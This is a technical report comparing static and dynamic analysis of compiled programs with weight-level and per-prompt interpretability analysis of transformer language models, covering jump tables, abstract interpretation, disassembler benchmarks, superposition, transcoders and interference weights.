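# Static and dynamic analysis of compiled programs and neural networks

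## Compiled programs, neural networks and two ways to analyse each

Static analysis and dynamic analysis are the two basic ways of finding out what a computer program does. Static analysis means reasoning about the program from its code, without running it, while dynamic analysis means reasoning from recorded runs on particular inputs. A compiler that rearranges code to make it faster relies on static analysis. Testing a program and profiling it to see where the time goes are both forms of dynamic analysis.

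Neural networks can also be analysed in two ways. A trained network consists of a large set of fixed numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Weight-level analysis describes the network from its parameters, without reference to a particular input. Per-prompt analysis describes what the network computes on one input, which for a language model is a prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, use both kinds of analysis and have compared their work to reverse engineering compiled programs since at least 2021.

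### What compilation removes

Programmers write source code in a language such as C. A compiler translates it into instructions that a processor can execute, and the file containing them is the compiled program, or binary. The processor does not need most of what makes source code readable. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis et al., 2024) reports that compilers discard, simplify or optimise away variable names, types, comments and control-flow structures (loops, if-then-else), among other things, to make the file smaller and faster.

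*ReSym* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example from a real project. In the source code, the test `msg->mode == 1` checks whether a message's "mode" field equals 1. Recovered from the binary, the same test becomes `*(int *)(a1 + 28) == 1`, which reads the four bytes starting 28 bytes past the address in `a1` as an integer and compares that integer with 1. The program behaves as before, but the line no longer shows that `a1` points to a message or that the number at offset 28 is its mode. A reader can work this out only from how the rest of the program uses those bytes.

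A disassembler turns a program's machine instructions into assembly code, a readable notation for the same instructions. A decompiler reconstructs plausible source code, with mixed success. Dramko and colleagues compared the output of four decompilers with the original source and sorted the discrepancies into 52 kinds of issue under 15 headings. Many only make the code harder to read, but others are errors. In one example, a function that returns nothing in the source returns a value in the decompiled code.

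Decompilers have particular trouble recovering control flow. According to *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, they could recover loops and branches easily if compilers translated C piece by piece. But modern compilers rearrange code as they optimise it, often so much that it no longer fits a neat nesting of loops and branches. The decompiler then resorts to `goto`, which jumps directly from one line to another. Compiled programs retain more traces of names and types than one might expect. ReSym, which combines fine-tuned language models with rule-based reasoning, recovered 56.4% of variable names and 64.6% of types.

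### Reading a binary and running it

An analyst who has only the binary can both read it and run it. Reading it is static analysis, which Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis* defines as examining the program text alone, building a model of the states the program could be in, and reasoning over its possible behaviours. The analyst does not need to choose an input first.

Analysts usually run a program with instrumentation, which is extra code that records what happens. Intel's Pin adds this code while the program executes. It intercepts the first instruction, generates a near-copy of the straight-line sequence that starts there, adds the analyst's recording code and runs the copy. When a branch leaves the sequence, Pin regains control and repeats the process at the branch's target. The *Pin 3.31 User Guide* includes a tool that adds one to a counter before every instruction. It counted exactly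 422,838 instructions in a single run of one version of `ls`, the Linux command that lists files.

The record contains only what happened during the run. Pin instruments only instructions that execute, with some exceptions for conditional branches. How Pin divides the code into blocks also depends on the run. The manual gives the example of four consecutive additions that a program can enter at any of the four. Under the textbook definition, each addition is a separate block. Pin counts one block of four instructions if the run enters at the first addition, and one block of three if it enters at the second.

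An analysis is sound if its result includes everything that can happen on any input. Coverage is the share of possible behaviour that the observed runs have exercised. Ernst (2003) saw static and dynamic analysis as complementary and urged researchers to combine them.

### The transformer

The networks in this report are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (around 50,000 in the models discussed below). It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer reads from the vector at each position and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all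 the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). If $x$ is the residual stream before such a pair, then

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. The attention heads, several to a layer, move information from one position to another. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the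 model assigns to it as the next token.

An attention head has two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") determines how much the head attends to each position. For position $i$, it computes a score $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$ for each earlier position $j$, and a softmax turns the scores into proportions $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The OV part (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from position $j$, which is $W_O W_V x_j$. The head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. The four matrices are the same for every input, but the proportions $A_{ij}$ change with every prompt. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining one run that records the attention proportions and a second that holds them at the recorded values. In their simplified models, which had no MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

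The split also produces a kind of bug, which the same researchers found by looking at the weights. Suppose one head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK part makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". Its OV part makes "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever any position attends to "keep", regardless of which word is at that position. So the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The models in which this analysis worked well had at most two layers, and the team reported much less success with MLPs.

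### Features, superposition and transcoders

Interpreting a weight requires knowing what it connects, which is usually described in terms of features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in a network that responds to an interpretable property of the input. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves. A feature need not coincide with a neuron. In some word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", so gender corresponds to a direction spread over many coordinates. Features are harder to define exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and is written with one of them in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron.

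Real networks are seldom that large, but the same paper shows how a smaller one can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The paper's simplest case has five features and two dimensions. The network compresses five numbers $x$ into two, $h = Wx$, and then approximates the original five as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. If the features are dense (most are present most of the time), the trained network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If they are sparse, it represents more than two, in directions that are not all at right angles.

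A small example shows why sparsity matters. Let the five directions have length one and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. With only feature 1 present, at strength 1, the five values of $W^T h$ are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU sets every value to zero except that of feature 1, which falls to 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their own values are only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 2 is left, even though it was absent from the input. This is called interference, and it does little harm overall if such pairs rarely occur. Superposition is also one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists superposition among the core hypotheses of mechanistic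 interpretability.

A transcoder is an attempt to undo the crowding. It is a trained stand-in for an MLP layer, made of many features of which few are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z$ the list of feature activations. The first term rewards imitating the original layer, and the second penalises activity. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates on a given residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion. In GPT2-small, an early language model, the team took one transcoder feature and computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly excite it. The highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk",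 "chenko" and "kowski", mostly the endings of Polish surnames. This took one matrix multiplication and no text at all.

Transcoders matter for the comparison with programs because they split one feature's direct effect on another into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. At a single token position, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is a virtual weight, the fixed strength of the direct connection between two units through the residual stream. Multiplying such weights by the activations on one prompt gives edges of an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

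But all this describes the stand-in, which can differ from the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can add to the outputs of later layers as well as their own. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident, and prompts it got wrong.

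### Where the comparison came from

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a large compiled binary. In this analogy, weights are the assembly instructions and neurons are roughly the registers or variables. A reverse engineer has to invent names for these, and the team used feature visualisations, images that show what a neuron responds to, as automatic variable names. Voss and colleagues thought it odd that researchers so rarely looked at weights beyond a network's first layer.

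Their article includes a case where reading weights misleads. To connect neurons several layers apart, the team multiplied the matrices in between and either ignored the nonlinearities or replaced them with linear functions. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond to a change from coarse to fine texture in either direction. High-frequency patterns excite these detectors in some contexts and inhibit them in others. The two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so there appears to be no connection. One remedy the article suggests is to look at the gradient on a particular example, which is per-input analysis.

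The article grew out of a document by Chris Olah, who took the idea further in June 2022 in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He compares a network's parameters to a program's binary, the architecture to the processor or virtual machine on which it runs, the activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. His main argument is that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so no one can understand a network by going through its outputs one at a time. The same holds for ordinary programs, but reverse engineers can understand them because the code is a compact description of what the program does on all inputs. The parameters are also a finite description, "if we can somehow understand them".

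That argument supports reading a network's weights, but only if the reader knows what the variables represent. A line such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who does not know what `x` and `y` are, and Olah concludes that finding the network's variables is arguably the central task. The parallel between programs and networks is weakest here. Processors have instructions that operate on whole bytes, which encourages programs to store one thing per byte. Activation functions similarly encourage networks to represent one feature per neuron, but networks often have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features.

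*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, describes the field as reverse engineering a network's learned weights into human-interpretable algorithms, much like recovering source code from a binary. Nanda then discussed the analogy with Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering. The notes of their call, published as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that experts hardly ever try to recover the whole source. They run the program on many inputs, form guesses about how it works inside, look for inputs that would distinguish between those guesses, and read closely only the part that matters.

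One of Yona's examples is finding where Photoshop checks its serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up window, so the analyst sets a breakpoint, an instruction to halt, everywhere the program creates one. The analyst then types in a wrong number and sees which breakpoint triggers. The call stack, the list of functions in progress at that moment, leads back to the code that checks the number. Reading the code also gives clues. For example, a block full of floating-point multiplication, called by code that handles images, is probably decompressing them. Yona also said that programs differ greatly from neural networks because programs represent their inputs in standard, well-known ways, whereas finding a network's representations takes a great deal of work.

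Nanda remarks in the notes that the distinction between static and dynamic analysis also applies to neural networks, where static analysis means analysing the weights and dynamic analysis means analysing the model on various inputs. The remark is a single line, with no supporting argument.

Florian Magin, a reverse engineer who works on automating the craft, replied that this account left out the tools. Experts can skim because programs such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja first run an automatic analysis, which can take hours on a large binary. It builds graphs of how control and data flow through the code and produces something close to C for a person to read. Decades of engineering went into this analysis, and Magin thought interpretability had more to learn from it than from the manual work. He also expected networks to be less convenient to analyse, because compilers typically save space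 by keeping a function in one place and calling it from elsewhere, while networks most likely don't.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model a network's weights as text, with no way to run the network, and calls the task "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation". *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Anthropic's model Claude, allows trial evaluations in two experiments, limited to between 5 and 50 batches.

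Reading a neural network's weights may be like reading a program's code, and tracing prompts through the network may be like running the program. If so, weight-level analysis should cover every input but include connections that never matter, while per-prompt analysis should be exact for the prompts traced but provide no information about any others.

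## Soundness, precision and coverage in binary analysis

For programs, "covering every input" and "being exact" can be defined using three sets. Given a question whose answer is a list, such as which addresses a particular jump can lead to, let $C$ be the set of everything that can happen on some input, $S$ the set that a static analysis reports as possible, and $D$ the set observed in recorded runs.

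The static analysis is sound if $C \subseteq S$, so that nothing possible is missing from its report. It is precise if $S \setminus C$, the part of the report that cannot happen, is empty or nearly so. The members of $S \setminus C$ are false alarms. For recorded runs, $D \subseteq C$, because whatever happened can happen. Their coverage is $|D|/|C|$, and the members of $C \setminus D$ are misses. An unsound static analysis has misses too, namely $C \setminus S$. With a sound one,

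$$D \subseteq C \subseteq S,$$

and the truth lies somewhere between the two results.

The literature uses the word "sound" inconsistently. Yannis Smaragdakis (2016) points out that people typically call a static analysis sound if it catches all bugs, but a dynamic analysis sound if it warns only of true ones. The meaning depends largely on what the tool is supposed to establish. In lecture slides, Smaragdakis gives the example that a sound verifier is a complete bug finder. If it never approves a faulty program, it never misses a fault. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, traces the word to mathematical logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments.

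### One jump, four answers

Compilers often translate a `switch` statement into a jump table, a list of addresses from which the program picks one while running. The resulting jump is indirect, meaning that the instruction does not contain its own target. A small example, written in C for readability:

```c
b = read_byte();                     // 0 to 255
if ((b & 1) && (b & 2)) return -1;   // reject if both low bits are 1
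i = b & 3;                           // keep only the two low bits
goto *table[i];                      // table has four entries, 0 to 3
```

The mask on the third line keeps the last two bits of the byte, so `i` is between 0 and 3. But the second line has already rejected every byte whose last two bits are both 1 (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 255), so `i` can only be 0, 1 or 2. The jump can therefore reach three targets, and no input leads to entry 3 in the table.

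A static analysis that ignores the mask and uses only the fact that `i` came from a byte has to allow 256 targets, 252 of them read from whatever lies in memory after the table. An analysis that tracks the range of each variable finds four. A test suite of the bytes 0, 1, 4 and 7 reaches two, because 0 and 4 both go to entry 0, 1 goes to entry 1, and the program rejects 7.

| Method | Targets | False alarms | Misses | Share of reported targets that are real |
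|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, ignoring the mask | 256 | 253 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Static, with ranges | 4 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Test suite | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Truth | 3 | | | |

If the code at entry 3 deletes a file, the range-based analysis reports a deletion that can't happen. The route from the first line to that code is an infeasible path, meaning one that the code seems to allow but no input can produce. If the code at entry 2 deletes the file instead, the test suite doesn't reveal the danger. Together, the two results show that entries 0 and 1 are reachable and that nothing beyond entry 3 is, which leaves entries 2 and 3 undecided.

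### Running a program on ranges

The analysis that found four targets is an example of abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Here the descriptions are intervals. Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, define an interval $[l, h]$ by a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be infinite, and order intervals by inclusion:

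$$[l_1, h_1] \subseteq [l_2, h_2] \quad \text{if and only if} \quad l_2 \le l_1 \text{ and } h_1 \le h_2.$$

Every instruction needs a rule, called a transfer function, that maps the intervals before the instruction to intervals wide enough to contain every possible result. For addition, the rule is $[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]$. Where two paths through the program meet, the analysis takes the smallest interval that contains both. If a variable is in $[0, 2]$ on one path and $[7, 9]$ on the other, the analysis gives it $[0, 9]$ afterwards, which includes 3 to 6 even though neither path produces those values.

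In the example, `b` starts in $[0, 255]$. The check removes every fourth value, but an interval can't have holes, so the analysis can at most lower the upper bound to 254. The mask then gives $[0, 3]$, which allows four targets. The false alarm comes from the line before the mask, where the interval could not represent which bytes the check had removed. If the program had masked first and then rejected `i == 3`, the interval would have shrunk from $[0, 3]$ to $[0, 2]$, which is exact, though rejecting `i == 1` instead would have left it at $[0, 3]$.

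Loops need an extra step because the analysis might otherwise never finish. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one each time round has the interval $[0, 0]$, then $[0, 1]$, then $[0, 2]$, and so on. The usual remedy, called widening, is to replace a bound with infinity if it keeps growing. The analysis then stops, but with a wider interval than necessary.

Other descriptions lose different information. Ernst's lecture slides show how several of them change when an instruction adds 1 to $x$. "$x$ is odd" becomes "$x$ is even", while "$x$ is prime" becomes "$x$ is anything". A description that listed every possible value of `b` would give exactly three targets for the jump above, because it could record the 192 values that pass the check. Listing every value is feasible for one byte, but a program that reads a hundred bytes has $256^{100}$ possible inputs, more than $10^{240}$.

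How much precision an analysis needs depends on the question. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* describes an error as a forbidden zone of states. In these terms, a false alarm occurs when the over-approximation $S$ overlaps the forbidden zone but the real behaviour $C$ does not. If the forbidden behaviour is jumping past the end of the table, the interval analysis raises no alarm. Because $C \subseteq S$, this proves that the jump stays inside the table. The extra target, entry 3, causes a false alarm only if the question is whether the program can reach that entry.

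### Why no analysis is always exact

A better choice of description would fix this example, but no choice works for every program. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for every program in finite time. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

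The jump table shows why. Suppose an analyser always finished and always determined correctly whether a program can reach entry 3. Take any program $P$ that contains no jump to entry 3, and any input $w$. Build a new program that runs $P$ on $w$ and then jumps to entry 3. It reaches entry 3 if and only if $P$ eventually stops on $w$, so the analyser could tell whether any program stops on any input. No procedure $H$ can do this, because $H$ would be wrong about a program that applies $H$ to its own text, loops forever if $H$ predicts that it will stop, and stops if $H$ predicts that it won't.

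An automatic analyser has to give up soundness, exactness or the guarantee of finishing. Abstract interpretation gives up exactness, and many bug finders give up soundness.

However, the theorem concerns all programs at once, and an exact answer about one particular program may be easy to compute. In the example, trying all 256 bytes is enough. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum rate of false alarms. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) describes an analyser that proved certain properties of large programs from a single family with hardly any false alarms. Its developers refined a general-purpose analyser and then let users adapt it to particular programs in the family. Sound analysis can therefore be quite precise, given that much work on one kind of program.

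### What recorded runs leave out

Coverage depends heavily on what one counts. *Learning from Executions* (Ernst and Perkins, 2005) lists statement, branch, path and value coverage among the options. The four-byte test suite above executes every line of the example and takes the check both ways, so its statement and branch coverage are both 100%. It reaches two of the three possible targets (67%) and tries four of the 256 possible bytes (1.6%).

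Calculating the 67% also requires knowing that there are three possible targets, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find out. An analyst with only the interval analysis would divide by four and get 50%. An analyst using an unsound tool that had found only entries 0 and 1 would get 100% and might stop testing.

In *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries*, Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues (2025) measured coverage on SPEC CPU 2006 and 2017, two standard collections of benchmark programs. With all three supplied workloads combined, the runs covered 47.5% of the code on average, with 88% for one program and 9.1% for `imagick`, an image-processing tool with many functions that the benchmark never uses. The team needed the source code to compute these percentages, so an analyst with a closed-source binary would not have them. More varied runs can greatly increase coverage. For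 the archiving program `rar`, combining runs with different options raised the number of distinct instructions observed from 3,800 to 22,000.

Ernst and Perkins told their audience that tests from almost anywhere work surprisingly well and that adding more soon brings diminishing returns. This is plausible for common behaviour, since ten random bytes would miss entry 2 of the example only about 6% of the time. But a random attempt has only about a one in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ chance of reaching code that runs only after a particular eight-byte password. A test suite's results may therefore stop changing even though none of its tests has ever run that code.

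A recorded run shows exactly what a program did, but not necessarily why. Andreas Zeller gives an example in the proceedings of the *Workshop on Dynamic Analysis (WODA 2003)*. A program computes a number `a` and prints it into a string, which comes out as "a = 0". Reading the code shows which earlier steps could have affected the string. Observing the run narrows these down and also shows that the computed value was not zero. The fault is in the format string, which treats `a` as an integer although it is a floating-point number. Zeller argues that establishing this requires an experiment in which the programmer changes the format and runs the program again to see whether the output is right.

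### What real tools miss

Most real static analysis tools aren't sound, although textbooks describe static analysis as accepting false alarms in order to be sound. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no realistic whole-program tool that avoided deliberately unsound choices. Such tools typically account for every possibility in most of a language but ignore a few features that are hard to handle. In JavaScript, for example, `eval` runs text as code. If a sound analysis can't work out the text, it has to assume that anything might happen next, which makes the rest of its report useless. In practice, the tool may assume that `eval` does nothing.

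Livshits and colleagues call these analyses "soundy" and defend them, provided that researchers openly state what they leave out. Many users, such as bug hunters, can tolerate a few misses. But very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, so a guarantee that excludes it may apply to hardly any real program. It is less clear how often programs rely on such features. When the group asked experts for a reliable survey of the dangerous features of C and C++, nobody could name one.

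Before a tool can analyze a binary, it has to find the code. Instructions and data are both stored as bytes, and an x86 instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long, so starting to decode one byte too late can produce a different sequence of instructions. Disassemblers use either linear sweep, which decodes the bytes in order and goes wrong where there is data among the code, or recursive descent, which starts at the program's entry point and follows the jumps. Recursive descent rarely mistakes data for code, but it can't follow an indirect jump whose targets it can't determine.

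Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, compared nine open-source tools and two commercial ones on 3,788 binaries, recording the correct answers while compiling the programs. Recursive descent alone missed 49.35% of the code on average. The tools make up most of the difference with heuristics, such as searching the gaps for byte patterns that commonly begin a function. These are the results for five tools that use recursive descent, on Linux programs compiled at a common optimisation level:

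| Tool | Instructions found, average | Instructions found, worst binary | Control-flow edges found | Jump tables resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 94.90% | 51.31% | 89.61% | 97.55% |
| angr | 99.98% | 99.23% | 94.95% | 70.07% |
| radare2 | 78.80% | 8.55% | 85.75% | 97.78% |
| IDA Pro | 99.95% | 98.15% | 92.74% | 99.59% |
| Binary Ninja | 98.79% | 72.01% | 98.27% | 95.81% |

At this setting, an average of at least 99.98% of the instructions that each of these tools reported were real. This fits the textbook description of dynamic analysis, in which nearly everything reported is true but some of what is true is missed. The linear sweep of `objdump` comes closer to the textbook description of static analysis. It found 99.94% of the instructions, but in the worst binary about 15% of what it reported was not code.

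How well a tool recovers jump tables depends on the details of its method. To find the number of entries in a table, radare2 looks for a comparison or subtraction just before the jump and takes its constant as the upper limit. In the example above the limit comes from a mask, so this method would find nothing or pick the wrong instruction. Ghidra accounts for masks. angr analyzes possible values more fully, but its public version looks back through at most three levels of basic blocks, the straight-line stretches of code between jumps. When Pang and colleagues extended this to ten levels, angr found the upper limit in 19.8% more jump tables. They tested tool versions from 2014 to 2020, so the exact rates are old.

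Calls through function pointers are harder still, since one call can go to different functions at different times. Ghidra reported targets for 88,078 such calls, but only one target each for 87,947 of them. According to *Disa (2025)*, some methods for recovering control flow omit indirect calls. *B-Side (2024)*, which identifies the system calls a binary can make, deliberately overestimates the targets of an indirect jump by assuming it can lead to any address that the program's code is seen to take. Even this overestimate is sound only if the disassembler has found all the relevant code.

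*Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs (2026)* still describes indirect calls as difficult to resolve once names and types have been removed. It adds that no earlier work explicitly addressed indirect tail calls in binaries. A tail call is a call at the end of a function that the compiler has turned into a jump. Pang and colleagues counted 35,087 indirect tail calls in their collection.

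Recorded runs can expose some of these errors. An instruction that has executed is certainly code, so a disassembler that doesn't list it is unsound, and a single run can prove it. Wijayadi and colleagues ran 40 benchmark programs and checked every executed instruction against the output of newer versions of the tools. For programs compiled with gcc and no optimisation, they found 9 errors in angr's output, 62,855 in Ghidra's, 88,249 in IDA's and 242,079 in radare2's. They found none for `objdump`. Since the runs covered only about half the code, the true numbers of missed instructions could be larger, and the method can't detect data listed as code in places that never ran. (The paper calls a disassembly sound if everything in it is genuine, $S \subseteq C$, which is the reverse of the definition above.)

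The totals are also a poor guide to any one program. On an unoptimised build of the Perl interpreter, radare2 made 13,869 errors and Ghidra made none. On an optimised build, Ghidra made 7,016 and radare2 made 9. Such errors can invalidate later analysis. If the disassembler misses the only call to a sensitive function, even a correct analysis of its output will produce the false result that the program never calls that function.

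### Two ways of choosing a subset

In his 2003 workshop paper, Ernst argued that static and dynamic analysis are less different than they look, because both directly consider only a subset of a program's executions. The test suite determines this subset in dynamic analysis, and the choice of description determines it in static analysis. One common static method considers in detail only executions whose data structures contain no chain of pointers longer than $k$, and another considers only executions that run each loop at most once. Generalising beyond the subset causes errors, which make dynamic analysis unsound and static analysis imprecise.

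With unlimited resources, neither static nor dynamic analysis would have to generalise. Dynamic analysis could run every input and so be sound, while static analysis could be exact by tracking the full state of every execution. In the jump-table example, both would work through the same 256 bytes. Ernst regards the usual methods in both kinds of analysis as "efficiency tweaks to an algorithm that works perfectly in theory".

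This explains why the two have similar limits, but it leaves out a difference that Ernst mentions only in passing, as a separate matter. A sound static analysis is pessimistic about the executions it hasn't considered in detail and assumes that they could do anything consistent with its description, whereas a dynamic analysis usually ignores them. This difference determines what one can conclude when something is absent from a result. If the interval analysis doesn't list a fifth target, there isn't one, but entry 2 could still be a target even if the test suite doesn't list it. A soundy tool is pessimistic about most of the language and optimistic about the rest, so an absence from its report is conclusive only for programs that avoid the features it ignores.

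### The argument from analogy

To apply this to a neural network, one can ask which features influence which others. Then $S$ is the set of connections found in the weights, $C$ is the set of connections that make a difference on at least one prompt, and $D$ is the set that appears in the attribution graphs of the traced prompts. The fit is imperfect because a jump either can or can't reach an address, while connections between features vary in strength, so someone has to decide how large an effect counts.

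The main obstacle to soundness in binary analysis is finding all the code. A network has no hidden code, because the file contains every weight and the architecture specifies how they combine. But the features are not in the file, so $S$ will omit any connection to a feature that nobody has found.

The argument that networks face the same trade-off as programs has four premises:

1. A reading of the weights covers every input, because the weights are the same for all of them.
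2. It pays for this coverage with spurious connections, which are present in the weights but make no useful difference to what the model does.
3. An attribution graph is exact for the prompt on which it is based.
4. It provides no information about other prompts.

If all four are true, weight-level analysis is to per-prompt analysis what static analysis is to dynamic analysis, and the ways of combining static and dynamic analysis that work for programs should also work for networks.

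## What the weights alone say, and interference between features

If reading a network's weights covers every input at the price of some useless connections, small models should show it most clearly, because researchers can multiply out all of their weights. What they calculate is the virtual weight from a source $s$ to a target $t$,

$$w_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t,$$

where $d_s$ is the vector that the source adds to the residual stream and $e_t$ is the vector with which the target reads from it. For transcoder features, these are the decoder and encoder vectors. A token can also be a source, in which case $d_s$ is its embedding, the vector that represents it at the start of the network. If the target is a logit, $e_t$ is one row of the final matrix.

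### Small models read from their weights

The simplest transformer that Elhage and colleagues examined has no layers. A matrix $W_E$ turns the current token into a vector and a matrix $W_U$ turns that vector into logits, so $W_U W_E$ is a table with one score for every pair of tokens. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

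An attention layer adds one term for each head $h$:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j,$$

where $t_i$ is a list with a 1 for the token at position $i$ and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The product $W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E$ is again a token-by-token table, which shows what each token makes more likely when the head attends to it. A second table for each head, $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, contains the scores that determine the attention.

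Large entries in both tables give three-token patterns called skip-trigrams. In one, "Israel" followed some way later by "K" makes "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Many of the patterns copy earlier text. For example, if " Ralph" appeared earlier as a single token with its leading space, a later "R" makes "alph" more likely.

The skip-trigram errors described earlier, such as "keep … in bay", follow from the shape of these tables. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a separate score for every combination of three tokens would take $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ numbers. A head has only two tables of 2.5 billion entries each, one for the first and second token and one for the first and third, so it can't store the fact that "bay" goes with "at" and not with "in". Anyone who knows this can predict the error without running the model, and the prediction holds for every text in which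 the head attends to "keep". The weights of this head don't determine whether the model will write "keep in bay", because other heads and the direct term also add to the logits. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the tables but did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions.

Their other caveats also concern inferring the model's behaviour from a single entry. A head's attention to a token depends on what else is in the text, because the proportions must add up to one. An entry can also be zero because a different head already performs that function. The tables are far too large to read in full, so the team looked for summaries. They used eigenvalues to find heads that copy. A positive eigenvalue means that the head turns some mixture of tokens into a positive multiple of that mixture, so those tokens together make themselves more likely. By this measure, 10 of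 the 12 heads in one model were copying.

But a summary of the table can be wrong. The two-token table with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet the first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues mention such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. They compare their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression, where the method is clear but nobody can keep all the coefficients in mind.

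### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition adds connections that serve no purpose. In the earlier example, five features have directions of length one, spaced 72° apart in a plane. If each feature has a target that reads along that feature's direction, the 5 × 5 table of virtual weights would ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each feature affected only its own target. That ideal table has five independent rows, but a table produced by passing everything through two dimensions can have at most two. The actual weights are 1 for a feature's own target, $\cos 72° = 0.31$ for the targets of its two neighbours, and $\cos 144° = -0.81$ for the targets of the two features further away.

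Suppose that a target fires when its input exceeds 1 and that activations range from 0 to 3. One neighbour contributes at most $3 \times 0.309 = 0.93$, which is too little to make the target fire. An interval analysis adds the ranges of the two neighbours' contributions and gets a maximum of 1.85, so it must report that the target may fire even when its own feature is absent. This is a false alarm if the two neighbours never occur together. An analyst can't tell from these 25 weights whether they ever do, because that depends on the inputs and on earlier layers.

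The conclusion that a single neighbour is harmless depends equally on the upper limit of 3. At an activation of 4, one neighbour contributes 1.24, which is enough to set off the target. If the analyst took the limit from a sample of ordinary text, an unusual prompt could push the activation above it and make the conclusion false.

### A useless connection in a trained model

An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because features share too few dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that these weights are a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to an explanation of the whole model, and that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. Their note used toy models, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in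 a transformer trained on real text, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

Their model has 2.9 million parameters and one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. The team left out the normalisation that most transformers apply between layers, so that every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. They trained the model on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP, and multiplied the matrices along each path. There are 5,120 sources, made up of the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 possible positions.

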